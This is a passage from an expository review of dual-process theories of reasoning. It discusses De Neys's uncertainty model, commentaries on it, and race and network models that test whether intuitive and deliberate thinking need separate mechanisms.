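Here I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. De Neys compares this to choosing a dessert. Someone who loves ice cream and dislikes cupcakes chooses at once, while someone who likes both equally has to think about it.

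The model can produce all four courses of thought on the bat-and-ball problem. The strengths below are invented, and the threshold is 0.6.

| Course of thought | Strength of 10 cents and 5 cents at first | Uncertainty | Strengths after deliberating | New uncertainty | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from the start | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.4 | – | – | 5 cents |
| Wrong, then corrected | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.3 | 5 cents |
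| Wrong and never questioned | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.3 | – | – | 10 cents |
| Wrong, questioned but kept | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 10 cents |

The person who corrects the error and the person who keeps it begin with the same strengths and differ only in what deliberation does, which the model does not specify. A person who looks for a reason to keep the answer of 10 cents and fails to find one may become more uncertain and deliberate for longer. This flexibility is realistic, but it lets the model fit almost any result unless researchers measure the strengths separately.

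Some evidence suggests that the strengths of the competing intuitions vary between people. Thompson and her colleagues (2018) had 224 people judge base-rate problems either by the stereotype or by the statistics, half of them under a strict deadline. When the two conflicted, people with high cognitive capacity were better at judging by the statistics, and people with low capacity were better at judging by the stereotype. The deadline did not change this pattern. For people with high capacity, then, the statistics interfered with judging by the stereotype, which suggests that the statistical answer had become the stronger intuition. But De Neys accepts that there is little direct evidence that practice produces such intuitions.

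He also doubts that the formula is right as it stands, because two very weak intuitions of 0.1 create as much uncertainty as two strong ones of 0.9. He suggests that multiplying by both strengths might help:

U = (1 − |I₁ − I₂|) × I₁ × I₂

Uncertainty is then 0.81 for the strong pair and 0.01 for the weak pair. But when nothing comes to mind, as at the start of many Games of 24, both strengths are zero, so the new formula gives zero uncertainty and the person would never start to deliberate on a problem that requires it. The original formula gives the maximum uncertainty of 1 in this case, as De Neys says it should. Fabio and Caprì defend the original in a published commentary on his article, arguing that uncertainty shouldn't depend on how strong the two intuitions are.

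### What each account predicts

The table gives rough predictions for problems with a lure. None of the accounts is precise enough to predict exact percentages.

| Account | Protocol of a person who ends with the right answer | Two-response experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Default-interventionist, basic form | Mentions the lure first, then rejects it | Nearly all first answers are lures, and right final answers are corrections |
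| Default-interventionist, with automatic mindware | Mentions the lure first unless the method is well practised | Right first answers come from people who know the method best |
| Parallel | Works towards the right answer from the start, perhaps alongside the lure | Under a deadline and a memory load, people mostly give the lure and have little reason to doubt it |
| Three-stage | Mentions the lure and gives reasons against it | Some first answers are right, and people doubt the lure only if they detect a conflict |
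| De Neys's model | Often gives the right answer at once, and hesitates when both answers appeal | Right first answers are common, and people with low confidence are likeliest to change their answer, in either direction |

No account explains all the evidence best. On Bago and De Neys's base-rate problems and syllogisms, most correct final answers had been correct from the start, which counts against the basic default-interventionist account. The stricter experiment on the Moses illusion fits that account much better, since most people who noticed the false name did so only when they had time to think. Doubts that arise under a deadline and a memory load are hard for parallel accounts to explain, although the load may not prevent deliberation completely.

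Under a parallel account, we would expect protocols that open with "call the ball x". To explain them under the other accounts, we have to assume that the person silently thought of 10 cents and felt some doubt, or that they don't trust quick answers to mathematical questions.

The three-stage account and De Neys's model are hard to tell apart. When Pennycook's students chose the stereotype without slowing down, they may have failed to detect a conflict, or they may have felt too little uncertainty to reach the threshold for deliberation in De Neys's model. Confidence ratings might separate these possibilities, because a person below the threshold should answer as fast as on an easy problem but with slightly less confidence.

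### Objections to De Neys's model

Several commentaries published with De Neys's article point out gaps in the model. Dewey accepts that intuition can suggest both answers but distinguishes suggesting an answer from choosing it. Both 10 and 5 cents could come to mind intuitively and create a conflict, even if people chose 5 cents only after deliberating. The argument about the switch therefore rules out exclusivity only for suggesting answers, not for choosing them. Dewey agrees that two-response experiments show that people also choose right answers intuitively, and recommends asking how likely each answer is to come from deliberation in given conditions. That seems sensible, since the share of right answers that people gave immediately varied widely between tasks.

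Ackerman and Morsanyi object that people in De Neys's model could think forever, because uncertainty never falls below the threshold for stopping if two answers remain equally attractive. They prefer a model in which people accept less confidence as time passes and also limit how long they will spend. For example, a person might want to feel 90% sure after ten seconds but settle for 60% after a minute. Beyond the limit, they may say "I don't know" or ask for help. De Neys partly anticipates this objection by suggesting that people may lose interest in a problem as thinking about it takes more time and effort, though he calls this speculative. Ackerman and Morsanyi's proposal is more specific about when people stop.

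Baron agrees that a person decides whether to continue, but thinks they do so many times. At each step they may add a possible answer, drop one or look for evidence, then judge whether to stop. This account suits long tasks such as buying a house, and would also suit a protocol from the Game of 24. Baron also suggests that some people defend an error when they deliberate because they dislike uncertainty itself, and so look for evidence that supports their first answer. He cites an experiment by Shynkaruk and Thompson in which people judged 12 syllogisms within ten seconds and then again with more time. Many became more confident in wrong answers that they hadn't changed.

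Cho and colleagues argue that control can begin before any conflict. People asked to choose food with their health in mind consider healthiness sooner and give it more weight. Training that tells people to expect trick questions may work in a similar way, by keeping the lure too weak to need suppressing. In De Neys's model, learning can change the strength of intuitions, but the model doesn't include this kind of deliberate preparation.

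Feiman's broader criticism applies to nearly all research with lures. He compares this research to studying how people walk by shackling weights to their ankles, which shows how they cope with the weights but not how walking works. For example, the psychologist Jean Piaget showed children two equal rows of coins, then spread one row out and asked again whether the numbers were the same. Six-year-olds said no, and Piaget concluded that they didn't properly understand number. Later researchers removed the misleading cue and found that much younger children understood a good deal.

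Feiman's objection is stronger against general claims about reasoning than against research on the narrower question of how people correct intuitive errors, because there the weights are part of what researchers want to study. De Neys limits his account to problems where an intuition conflicts with logic, probability or mathematics, and to similar conflicts in moral and social decisions, so it leaves out much of what people do when they deliberate.

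### Whether one mechanism is enough

Braem and colleagues accept that people monitor uncertainty but see no need for a separate deliberate system. In their view, a single process gathers evidence for the possible answers until it has enough for one of them. When people feel uncertain, they need more evidence before they answer. Ainslie similarly argues that speed and effort vary continuously, with no obvious point where one kind of thinking ends and another begins.

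Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Computational models of dual system reasoning*, tested this idea with race models. In a race model, a decision goes as follows:

1. Evidence for the right answer and evidence for the lure build up separately, with some random variation.
2. The person gives whichever answer first collects enough evidence to reach a boundary.
3. If the two totals are close, the person has low confidence.

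Purcell and colleagues fitted six versions of the model to data from two-response experiments. The simplest used the same settings for the first and final answers. Others allowed the rate at which evidence builds up, or how strongly the answers inhibit each other, to change between the two. In others still, the changes depended on people's confidence in their first answer. The simplest version fitted best for about 70% of individuals. For a minority, a version in which first-answer confidence changed the boundary fitted best. The researchers describe these results as preliminary, and they were still checking whether their method could recover known settings from simulated data.

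They compared the versions using the Bayesian information criterion, which favours models that make the data probable but penalises them for each adjustable parameter. With 40 observations from one person, the criterion favours a model with one extra parameter only if it makes the data more than √40 (about 6.3) times as probable. So when each person answers few questions, the criterion can favour the simplest version even if their thinking did change a little between the two answers.

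A simple race model also has trouble explaining some corrections. If evidence for the lure builds up faster than evidence for the right answer, requiring more evidence makes the lure more likely to win, because random variation has less influence over a longer race. Extra time would help only people for whom evidence for the right answer was already building up faster. The Moses questions would therefore be a hard test for the model, since accuracy on them more than doubled when people had time to think. The obvious way for a race model to explain such a large gain is to let further thought change how fast evidence builds up.

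Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, took another approach. They asked 128 people to make 60 choices between two stocks, using predictions from four experts whose past accuracy was on the screen. They told 67 people to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and 61 to decide consciously and take their time. In one of the choices, the experts predicted the following:

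| Expert's past accuracy | Stock A | Stock B |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | Good | Good |
| 87% | Good | Bad |
| 76% | Bad | Good |
| 60% | Bad | Good |

Counting good predictions favours B, by three to two. But an expert who is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so a better method subtracts 50 points from each expert's accuracy. It then adds the result for a good prediction and subtracts it for a bad one:

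A: 37 + 37 − 26 − 10 = 38

B: 37 − 37 + 26 + 10 = 36

This narrowly favours A. A person could also choose A by following only the most accurate expert who distinguishes between the stocks.

Forst and Glöckner compared these step-by-step strategies with an interactive activation model, in which experts and stocks are points in a network. Activation spreads back and forth between the experts and the stocks, while the stocks inhibit each other. As one stock gains activation, so do the experts who favour it, and this continues until the activations stabilise. The model predicts a slow decision when the network takes long to stabilise, and low confidence when the stocks end up with similar activation.

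People told to decide intuitively averaged 5.6 seconds per choice and those told to deliberate averaged 9.2 seconds, so the instructions worked. Deliberation raised the proportion of good choices from 87% to 91%. The network model best described 59% of people when choices, times and confidence were considered together, and it predicted times and confidence somewhat more accurately for those told to deliberate. The proportions of people using each strategy did not differ reliably between the groups.

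However, the weighted calculation best described 24% of the intuitive group and 33% of the deliberate group, a difference in the direction a two-process theory would predict. Forst and Glöckner chose their sample size to detect a medium difference in strategies, and this one was smaller, so they could easily have missed a real shift. The intuitive group also had no deadline, and 5.6 seconds is enough for some deliberation. The task had no lure, either, so few people would have needed to override an answer.

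A good fit shows that a theory can reproduce the measurements in that experiment without a second mechanism. It also shows that slower, more accurate and more conscious decisions don't by themselves require one. Theories that can be fitted to data in this way have an advantage over purely verbal theories, which rarely predict exact decision times or confidence ratings.

A model's good fit doesn't show that only one process was at work, as Forst and Glöckner point out. Researchers can compare a model only with the alternatives they include, and an untested model might fit as well. A model may also describe different kinds of thinking in the same terms. If one person solves the bat-and-ball problem with algebra and another remembers the method from school, a race model can describe both as evidence building up for 5 cents. If their answers, response times and confidence match, the model can't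 distinguish them, though a think-aloud protocol might.

Finding that people need different settings for quick and slow answers wouldn't prove that there are two processes, because one mechanism can run with different settings. Rumana has proposed asking whether people add mental effort in separate steps or continuously. In *Analytic Engagement and the Perils of Reframing the Dual- and Single-Process Models Debate*, De Neys doubts that even this would settle the matter. He also argues that single-mechanism theories must still account for why people sometimes go beyond their first answer. Braem and colleagues' explanation is that people learn from experience how much uncertainty should make them demand more evidence. Researchers can test this without deciding how many processes there are, for instance by rewarding people for rechecking some kinds of problem and seeing whether they later hesitate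 over similar ones.
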